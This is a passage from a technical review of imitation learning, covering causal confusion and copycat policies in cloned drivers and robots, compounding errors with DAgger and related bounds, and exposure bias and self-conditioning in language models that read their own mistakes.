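The loss column, which Wang and colleagues label perplexity, is the average log loss, so 0.989 and 0.834 correspond to perplexities of 2.69 and 2.30. With both kinds of sketch, showing the networks the car's history improved their predictions but worsened their driving. Collision counts varied a lot from drive to drive, so the pattern across the table is stronger evidence than any single pair of numbers. A high loss was still a useful warning, since networks that received only the sketch, without the camera image, had losses of 1.38 to 1.52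 and never learned to match the autopilot.

Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues blamed causal confusion. Overfitting in the usual sense would have made the held-out loss worse, but here it improved. A gap between recorded and live scores can also have other causes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, notes that tests on recordings often penalise a manoeuvre that differs from the expert's but is just as good, and that the other cars in a recording usually can't react.

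In many of these cases, the misleading cue is the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action correctly predicts the driver's action in every frame except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. If that policy drove the car, it would wait at the light forever. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from what it sees, as it can from two consecutive camera frames.

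The test for copying used a small network trained to predict each action from the previous nine, on both the expert's runs and the clone's own. The clone was easier to predict than the expert in all six simulated robot tasks. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the clone. More predictable clones also tended to earn less reward, and some cloned "cheetah" robots never started moving.

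*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls the same fault the inertia problem. A car that is barely moving in the recordings is usually waiting, so low speed is correlated with not accelerating. A clone that learns this correlation stops too often and has trouble starting again.

### A policy for every possible set of causes

With n inputs, each of which either influences the expert or doesn't, there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues cover all of them with one network. At each training step, the program draws a random list G of n ones and zeros, and sets to zero every input whose entry in G is 0. The network receives the remaining inputs together with G, and learns to predict the expert's action from them. The training objective is

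average over G of loss( f(X ⊙ G, G), A )

where X is the list of inputs, A is the expert's action, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. After training, each choice of G gives a different policy. If G hides the brake light, the policy has to use the road.

The next stage is to find the right G, which requires information beyond the recordings. One option is to pick a G, run its policy for one episode and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and the program favours the better-scoring choices in the next round. The other option is to run a mixture of the policies, collect the situations in which they disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. The program then favours the graphs whose policies agree with the expert's answers.

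Trying policies out recovered most of the lost reward in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes and identified the true causes. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a network that had never seen the planted number. Expert queries also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do well. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for earning reward.

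They also checked whether a standard statistical test could find the causes from recordings alone. The test measures whether an input still gives information about the expert's action once the previous moment is known. In MountainCar, no input passed. The two true causes and the planted action each shared between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, but less than 0.03 bits after the test accounted for the previous moment. The car's position and speed follow from the previous moment by fixed rules, so they add almost no information to it, even though the expert acts on them.

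The repair needs either an expert to question or a setting where bad policies can run safely, because trying out the brake-light policy means letting it drive. It also needs inputs that each stand for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered the reward even before any confusion. Even 30 inputs allow about a billion graphs, and the search is manageable only because the regression treats each input's contribution as separate.

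Later methods avoid the full search by assuming more. Wen and colleagues assume that the misleading cue is the previous action. Their method, which needs only recordings, trains a second network to recover that action from the policy's internal summary. It trains the policy to prevent that recovery while keeping any information that the next action shares with the previous one.

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that the inputs include every influence on the driver's speed. The method keeps an input only if its past values improve predictions of the speed, which cut 128 inputs to two. In a driving simulator, this reduced failures from inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. Both measures matter because a car that simply presses the throttle more often will stall less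 but crash more.

The size of the search is still a problem for newer robot policies. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the choice of graph into a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The image encoder produces 153,600 numbers per picture, so trying every graph is infeasible.

### Wrong causes or too little data

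*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) rejects the causal diagnosis because a confounder has to be hidden, and in these experiments the policy can see everything relevant. In the table of 1,000 frames, the driver never brakes when the light is on and the road is clear, and always brakes when a pedestrian appears and the light is off. These responses are correct, and they would stay the same if someone set the light by hand, but the two cases make up only 10 of the 1,000 frames. Plain cloning would learn the right policy with unlimited data that covered every situation and a network flexible enough to fit it.

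On this view, the policy makes its few errors mostly in situations that the expert rarely met, and its own actions then keep leading it back to those situations. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes once by mistake, detects that it has just braked, and brakes again. They also repeated earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with better optimisation and different networks, and report that plain cloning did reasonably well. With 25 demonstrations per task, it came close to the expert on most of seven common control tasks. In Hopper, for example, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They conclude that these tasks are too easy to show the failures that engineers see in real vehicles.

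Their objection shows how the brake light differs from the two boxes. The cloned driver has too much information, so covering the dashboard helps, as do more recordings if they include enough of the rare frames. Self-delusion arises when a model has too little information. The player of the box game needs another input, and more recordings don't help. Although the remedies differ, Shao and colleagues note that both problems can fit in one mathematical framework, which models the misleading correlation as a hidden factor behind earlier situations and the expert's current action.

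Both sides agree that the recordings cover some situations too thinly and that a low held-out loss won't reveal this, but they disagree about what to do. If the cause is missing coverage, a developer should collect more varied demonstrations or reduce the number of distinct situations the policy has to handle. Spencer and colleagues propose giving more weight to demonstrations of situations that the learner often reaches in a simulator. This method works only if the expert sometimes visited those situations.

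An experiment in *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) supports the coverage view. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places between runs, so it needed to remember how many it had pressed. The researchers added a training objective that rewarded the network for tracking that number. On held-out expert recordings, the network's count became more accurate. On the robot's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from about 56% to 19%. The expert does act on the count, so the objective pushed the network towards the right cause, but the network had learned to read the count from details that hold only in clean expert runs.

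Their remedy is to give the policy a few key frames, such as the moments when a button goes down, instead of the whole history. The policy then receives nearly the same input from a fumbled attempt as from a smooth one. On four tasks with real robots, the success rate was 70% higher than with the best alternative they tested.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Fewer policies copy their previous action than the early studies suggest. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on two kinds of policy. Older policies that output a single best action were more repetitive than the expert. Diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, made too little use of their past actions. Training diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled their average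 success rate when they had a long history. Mark and colleagues found that this training helped only in some tasks.

Mark and colleagues also found that predicting the next 50 actions at once, rather than the next 10, made a policy rely less on misleading details of its history. This may be partly because repeating the last action is a poor guess for what an expert will be doing 50 steps later.

Extra inputs still harm performance in current systems. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), adding past camera frames cut a robot's success from 65.7% to 43.7% on tasks that didn't require memory. A compressed memory raised it to 68.0%, so the drop came from the form of the history rather than its presence. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports a case similar to covering the dashboard. Policies that received the robot's own body position had memorised the training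 movements. When the cameras showed everything the task needed, removing that input raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions.

Misleading cues can also come from the background. A robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, a white background went with horizontal pulls, so against a white background the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in only 44% of trials. The researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data, and success rose to 84%. A rival method, which compared failed runs with successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

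Robots that take spoken or written instructions can learn to ignore them. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot policy without showing it any instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for a policy that received them. In the training scenes, the objects on the table usually gave the task away. *APT* (2026) proves how little the loss can reveal in such a case. Let v be what the camera sees, ℓ the instruction and a the action. If the scene leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, so that H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε, then

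H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ ε

The left side is the extra loss of the best policy that ignores instructions, compared with the best policy that uses them. If each scene comes with its usual instruction 99% of the time and one alternative 1% of the time, ε is only 0.056, so a policy could ignore every instruction and still look almost perfect on held-out data.

### What could play the brake light's part in dialogue

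The inequality also applies beyond robots, to any part of the input that the rest nearly determines, including a user's question. Suppose recorded library clerks answer casually when visitors ask about opening hours, and carefully, with phrases such as "let me double-check", when they ask about handling a rare manuscript. Most visitors stay on one subject, so careful turns usually follow careful turns. A model trained on these transcripts could learn to be careful when its own last turn contained such a phrase, instead of when the question calls for it. The phrase corresponds to the brake light, and the question to the pedestrian. If a visitor then asked about opening hours first and the manuscript second, the model might answer the manuscript question casually. Held-out transcripts would rarely contain that switch.

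This example is invented, but an experimenter could test it by keeping the visitor's question fixed and adding or removing the phrase in the model's previous turn. If the next answer becomes more or less careful, the model is using the phrase. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies a similar test to robots by changing a policy's stored memory while the current view stays the same. It also measures whether the robot completes the task, since a memory can change what a policy does without helping the robot succeed.

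The nearest evidence from language models is about copying past actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a written record of someone pressing ten buttons with different payouts, and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its payout. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, though it tended to settle too early on whichever tried button had paid best. Schmied and colleagues link the small model's habit to the copycat problem and suspect that it comes from training on prediction alone. The difference between the two models suggests that larger models may largely avoid this habit in simple cases.

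In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models working through mazes, web shops and other tasks over many turns. They measured attention, which is how strongly a network weights each earlier token. As a conversation grew, the models paid more and more attention to their own previous replies, while attention to the user's turns stayed about the same. Much of the weight went to the matching position in earlier replies, as if the model were copying from a template.

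Removing old turns raised average scores over eight tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. GPT-4o-mini rose only from 64.6 to 66.0, and it did better with the full history in two of the tasks. Wan and colleagues also trained models to prefer the action they would have chosen with a short history over the one they chose with a long history. This raised Qwen3-8B's scores by a few points without any expert or reward.

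Shortening a conversation changes more than the opportunity to copy, and attention patterns don't establish what caused a reply. Both teams also measured the copying in small or older general-purpose models, not in clones of a particular expert. An equivalent of the Pong experiment would be to train a language model on an expert's dialogues with a known cue planted in them, and then break the link between the cue and the expert's reasons. Without such an experiment, there is little direct evidence that causal confusion affects dialogue, and the argument relies mostly on work with robots and on the mathematics.

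## Long runs: how fast small errors of imitation grow

A cloned driver that brakes once by mistake reaches a situation the expert rarely met, where a second mistake is more likely. Suppose a copy disagrees with the expert on 1% of the steps in held-out demonstrations and then acts alone for 100 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the copy would make one per run on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the run's length rather than in proportion to it.

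### From one mistake to a hundred

Let T be the number of steps and ε the copy's error rate in situations from the expert's own runs. Each step costs between 0 and 1. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copy meets the same situations as the expert until its first mistake, so ε applies up to that point. The probability of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most ε added up over T steps, which is Tε. A run with a mistake can cost at most T more than the expert's. So

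extra cost ≤ Tε · T = T²ε

For the 1% copy, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100, which is every step of the run. The true number of wrong steps is lower than 100, because a mistake halfway through can't affect the steps before it. The number also depends on what the copy does after a mistake. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps.

| After a mistake, the copy | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
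| is back on course at the next step | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| has a 1 in 5 chance of recovering at each later step | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| never recovers | 3.0 | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 6.25 | 25 | 100 |

Doubling the run roughly doubles the number of wrong steps if the copy can recover, but if it can't, going from 25 to 50 steps multiplies that number by 3.6. All three copies have the same error rate on the expert's recordings, so a developer could not tell them apart from that rate alone.

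The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction in which a 1% error rate leads to about 29 wrong outputs in 100.

### Asking the expert about the copy's mistakes

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which works as follows:

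1. The trainer records the expert and trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy acts on its own for some runs.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. These answers go into the dataset, but nobody carries them out.
4. The trainer fits a new policy to all the data so far and returns to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach. After the last round, the trainer keeps the policy that performs best on validation.

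DAgger's guarantee uses the error rate on the policy's own runs, so let ε now stand for that. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the policy controls the first few steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the policy errs at that step, and then it costs at most u. Moving it from the start of the run to the end takes T such moves, so

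extra cost ≤ uTε

Recoverability means that u is small. If an expert could undo any wrong turn while losing only 5, the 1% copy would lose at most 5 over 100 steps. On a cliff road, u could be 100, and the bound would be 100, the same as for plain cloning. The model class must also contain a policy that predicts the expert well in all the situations collected, and the guarantee requires more rounds for longer runs.

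Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports that plain cloning failed three or four times per lap. More laps from the human expert didn't help, because most of them were alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track at all.

In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its recordings never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger's policies learned to do this and traveled about 3,000 units in stages roughly 4,250 units long. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the model read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue. Plain cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. Most of the model's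 input was the image of the next letter, which an earlier mistake can't change.

### When the length of the run drops out

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard reason for preferring methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that such methods are often unnecessary when plain cloning uses log loss. Their proof compares whole runs instead of single steps.

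Two copies can both err on 1% of steps but differ in how their errors are distributed. The scattered copy errs at random, so it disagrees with the expert somewhere in 63% of 100-step runs. The clustered copy matches the expert throughout 99 runs out of 100 and is wrong at every step of the other one. The clustered copy can lose at most 1% of the total reward, because mistakes in one run can't affect another. The scattered copy could lose up to 63%, but its errors are easier to detect by comparison with demonstrations, so training is unlikely to produce it. It has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of matching ten demonstrations from start to finish, compared with 90% for the clustered copy.

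The proof makes this precise for a deterministic expert. Let ρ be the probability that the copy and the expert disagree at least once in a run, and let R be the largest possible total reward.

- The copy loses at most R · ρ, since it earns the same as the expert whenever they never disagree.
- ρ has the same value whether the expert or the copy is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. An error rate per step has no such symmetry, and converting it from the expert's situations to the copy's is what costs the extra factor of T.
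- Log loss adds up to the negative log probability of a whole demonstration, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole runs. Standard statistical results limit how far the fitted distribution can be from the expert's, and this in turn limits ρ.

With n demonstrations, a class of |Π| possible policies and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, the result is

lost reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

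T doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million possible policies and δ at 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss below 1% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

However, R and |Π| can depend on the length. R stays fixed in a task that ends in a pass or a fail, but if every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to T. If the model also has separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T as well, and the quadratic growth returns. Language models share their parameters across all tokens, so they avoid this second factor.

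An expert who chooses at random is harder to copy. The guaranteed loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and when every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². Questioning the expert doesn't remove this worst case. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of questioning the expert can beat plain cloning for every class of policies that contains the expert's policy.

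DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one constructed two-step task, the expert's first move is very complicated, but any error in it is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction in a few episodes, while plain cloning needs enough demonstrations to learn the complicated move.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts on runs of 50 to 500 steps, rescaling rewards so that length alone could not change the total. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, the gap between clone and expert was about the same at all lengths. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the gap shrank slightly as runs got longer, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more data.

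The text task gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings of three kinds of bracket, closing each in the right order, and earned a point only if the whole string was valid. With the number of demonstrations fixed, a clone of this model did worse on longer strings. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings need a more complex expert, so log|Π| has to grow. As evidence, they report that the expert network's weights grew with string length, although weight size is only a rough measure of complexity.

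These experiments suited the theory because each clone had the same network design as its expert and could in principle match it exactly. With log loss, held-out loss was a good guide to behavior, and during a Walker2d training run, lower held-out loss went with higher reward. Policies trained with squared error earned quite different rewards even when their held-out losses were nearly the same.

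### Text that continues itself

The corresponding problem in text generation is called exposure bias. A model trained on people's text has to continue its own, and an odd word early on may lead to odder ones later. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The bounds for cloned drivers then apply to text, so the total error over T tokens lies between Tε and T²ε, where ε is an average log loss relative to a perfect writer.

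In one experiment, the smallest GPT-2 model continued 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles to a maximum length of 512 tokens. Another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, stood in for the perfect writer. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. Perplexity, which is measured only on text by people, correlated almost perfectly with the error per token on such text (0.9997), but much more weakly with the error per token when the model continued its own text (0.40).

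The total error grew far less than the quadratic bound allows. At several hundred tokens, the bound would allow a total several hundred times the linear minimum Tε. The measured total was 61% above the minimum when the program always picked the most likely token, and 39% above it when the program drew tokens at random from the model's probabilities. This difference shows that the excess depends on how the program chooses tokens as well as on training. Even a perfect predictor reproduces its training text only if the program samples from its probabilities. When the program always took the most likely token, GPT-2 repeated one sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

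He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a language model on Wikipedia and had it continue openings taken either from real text or from its own output. If errors build up, real openings should lead to better continuations, and longer openings should widen the gap. On BLEU, which scores overlap with human writing, the ratio of the two scores stayed within 0.3% of 1 for openings of 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the words of a real opening did more harm, raising the ratio to 1.06 at 20 tokens and 1.10 at 60. Even then the model soon returned to fairly good prose, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

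The two results may be compatible. If the 39% excess built up steadily over about 500 tokens, it would be only about 5% after 60 tokens, which an overlap score could easily miss. Such scores also measure whether text reads like Wikipedia, and a model can recover fluency without correcting a false date it gave earlier.

### Success as p to the power t

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a simpler argument to conclude that models that write one token at a time are doomed. If each token keeps the answer correct with probability p, an answer of t tokens is correct with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, the probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at this 1% error rate, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

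The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. LeCun stated the first assumption on a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He also called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes.

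The 1% copy does much better if either assumption fails. The clustered copy has the same error rate, but because its errors are far from independent, 99% of its 100-step runs are flawless. The copy with a 1 in 5 chance of recovering at each step has a 95% chance of being on course at step 100. Recovering later is enough for a proof or a program that the model can revise before handing it over, but not for a conversation in which the user has already acted on the mistake.

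Recovery can also come from outside the model. Miranda considers systems with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof and lets the model try again. If the verifier caught every wrong step and the model got one independent retry, the error rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and 99% of 100-step proofs would succeed. Miranda proposes fitting both the pᵗ curve and a model with recovery to measured success rates at different lengths, because we can't tell from the algebra which one describes a real system.

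Another objection is about what counts as an error. LeCun's e, which is 1 − p, is the probability that a token leaves the set of correct answers. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that text can drift away from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true. Counting every unusual token as an error would therefore make e too large.

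### When the model cannot represent the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the record includes the state the expert acted on and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert's policy. The first assumption fails when some of that state is hidden, like the location of the prize in the two-box game. The second fails when the model is too small for its task, a problem statisticians call misspecification. This could happen when a small model learns to imitate a large one, or when any model of limited size learns from the whole internet.

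Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that length matters again in this case. They measure how far a model's distribution over whole texts is from the expert's, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. If the best model in the class is at a distance of 0.01 and texts are 100 tokens long, then on some problems training on log loss picks a different model, whose distance is on the order of 0.01 × 100 = 1.

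In an extreme case, a nearly perfect model gives probability zero to one rare sentence. If that sentence appears in the data, the model's log loss is infinite, so training selects a model that is mediocre everywhere instead. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the same problem can occur in milder cases, where no probability is close to zero.

A modified log loss keeps the penalty roughly proportional to length, but it requires the expert's own probabilities at each step, which are available if the expert is another language model. No loss that adds up separate scores for each token can do better in general, including the losses used in methods like DAgger. A method that compares whole texts could avoid the penalty entirely, and the demonstrations contain enough information for it. But under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can come close to this, even for a simple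 class of models.

### Actions on a continuous scale

A copy can choose exactly the same word as the expert, but when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the two will differ slightly at nearly every step. ρ is then close to 1, and the bound based on it is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially. For example, a one-millimetre error that grew by 10% per step would be nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of any single push soon fades.

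The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Both systems are stable if left alone, and each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. If the learner imitates the expert closely, its feedback destabilises one of the systems, and tiny errors there grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none gave larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every learned policy.

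The theorem covers copies whose action varies smoothly with the current state and has at most a fixed amount of random noise. It shows that hard systems exist, but not that they are common. Foster and colleagues found no such growth in Walker2d, where actions are also continuous. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking). Even plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. If the system itself is unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth.

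## The running sum: language models that read their own mistakes

GPT-2's errors built up as it continued its own text, but text can also become harder to continue just because it is longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two causes by editing the chat history. Models made more mistakes when their earlier replies contained mistakes. The paper calls this self-conditioning.

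### One word per turn

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user gives one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "river" is 45, "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct replies are 45, 57 and 27. The conversation supplies both the facts and the plan, so the model only has to repeat the same step.

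Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest step is right, whatever the total before it. Suppose the model replies 55 to "apple" and then 25 to "chair". The run counts as a failure for task accuracy, but its last turn counts as correct because 25 is 30 less than 55.

Sinha and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant turn accuracy of 99% would have been at 86% after 15 turns. Turn accuracy fell as the conversations went on, so the decline wasn't just a constant error rate compounding. The models could look up numbers alone or add them alone almost perfectly over long runs, but had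 trouble when they had to do both while keeping a total.

### Histories with planted errors

To find out why turn accuracy fell, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format. They set the share of invented totals that were wrong and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

When every earlier total was right, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which must be an effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect, so greater size largely removed this effect over 100 turns. It did not remove self-conditioning, since accuracy at turn 100 fell in the large models too as the share of wrong totals rose.

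*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports the same two causes of error in long answers with a single correct form, such as the entries of a matrix. Corrupting earlier entries led to later errors, which depended more on the correctness of the whole answer so far than on that of the nearest entries. Length also added some errors, but only up to a limit.

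An old mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row and number each one. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. In 20 new runs, Serval changed one of the model's own past numbers to be 10 too high. The numbering in all 20 runs was still exactly 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later, so the model was adding one correctly to a wrong number. When a reminder of the true number came before each message, the numbering was right again within two steps.

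This doesn't contradict the running-sum result, since adding one is much easier than a lookup followed by a two-digit addition. Serval also found that a block of irrelevant text before each record caused numbering mistakes in all 20 runs, even with no planted error.

### Thinking and other remedies

Qwen3 can also run in a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the model to produce correct answers more than likely continuations. Its earlier reasoning is also removed from the record after each turn, so it starts afresh each time. The written reasoning never referred back to earlier totals. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still lost accuracy as the planted errors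 increased.

Deleting old turns helped ordinary models, but this works only because the last total contains everything the next turn needs. *LEAD* (2026) argues that shortening the context matters less than isolating each step while keeping just enough nearby context to catch an error. When asked to recheck the previous total, Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks soon filled its context window. Qwen3 in thinking mode gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes recalculated incorrectly.

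Thinking also let models add many more numbers in one turn. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Both companies have since released much stronger models, but some of these still do worse on long tasks than on short ones. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. Fable 5.1, working through Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-6 Astra both scored about a fifth as much on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of earlier errors from that of length.

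*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) gives a more hopeful example, in which a model worked through MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Repeating the basic operations and comparing the answers made the arithmetic reliable. According to Serval, the model did lose track of the round number, which it had to remember without writing it down.

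Self-conditioning may also occur outside such exercises. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents. They estimate that something similar was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on simulated household tasks. They relied on their own judgement because it is often unclear which step of a run was wrong.

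### Wrong drafts of the same problem

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thinking lets a model reread a bad solution and improve it without being misled by its errors. The study covered 11 reasoning models and eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model solved a problem either from scratch or after seeing one or two wrong drafts, with an instruction to check each draft first. The drafts came from three strong open models, on problems those models solved only some of the time.

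Wrong drafts typically lower the open models' accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 20 percentage points, and often by more outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
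| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The drops for the two closed models are small for a test with so few problems, and on another set Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% with no draft and with one wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues tested the closed models only on competition mathematics.

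The experimenters used the Game of 24 to measure how the drafts affected the reasoning. In this puzzle, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the experimenters counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. By this measure, solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were.

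Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. When the models judged the draft wrong themselves, the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. This comparison favors the models because it leaves out every attempt in which they missed the error.

Repeated revision can therefore lower accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate from round to round as it revised its own answers, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved with more attempts. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. With one wrong draft in its context, its score on the 2024 examination rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with no draft. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

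Both experiments tested Qwen3 models that reason before answering, and only the wrong drafts made them perform worse. In the running sum, the wrong totals were in the Assistant's own earlier turns, and the model could ignore them because the dictionary and all the words were in its context. In the draft experiment, the wrong text came from other models and addressed the problem the model had to solve, and the prompt told the model to examine it. The results are compatible if reasoning protects a model mainly when it can work without the wrong text. The poor results from rechecking old totals also fit this interpretation.

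### The same mistake in another speaker's turn

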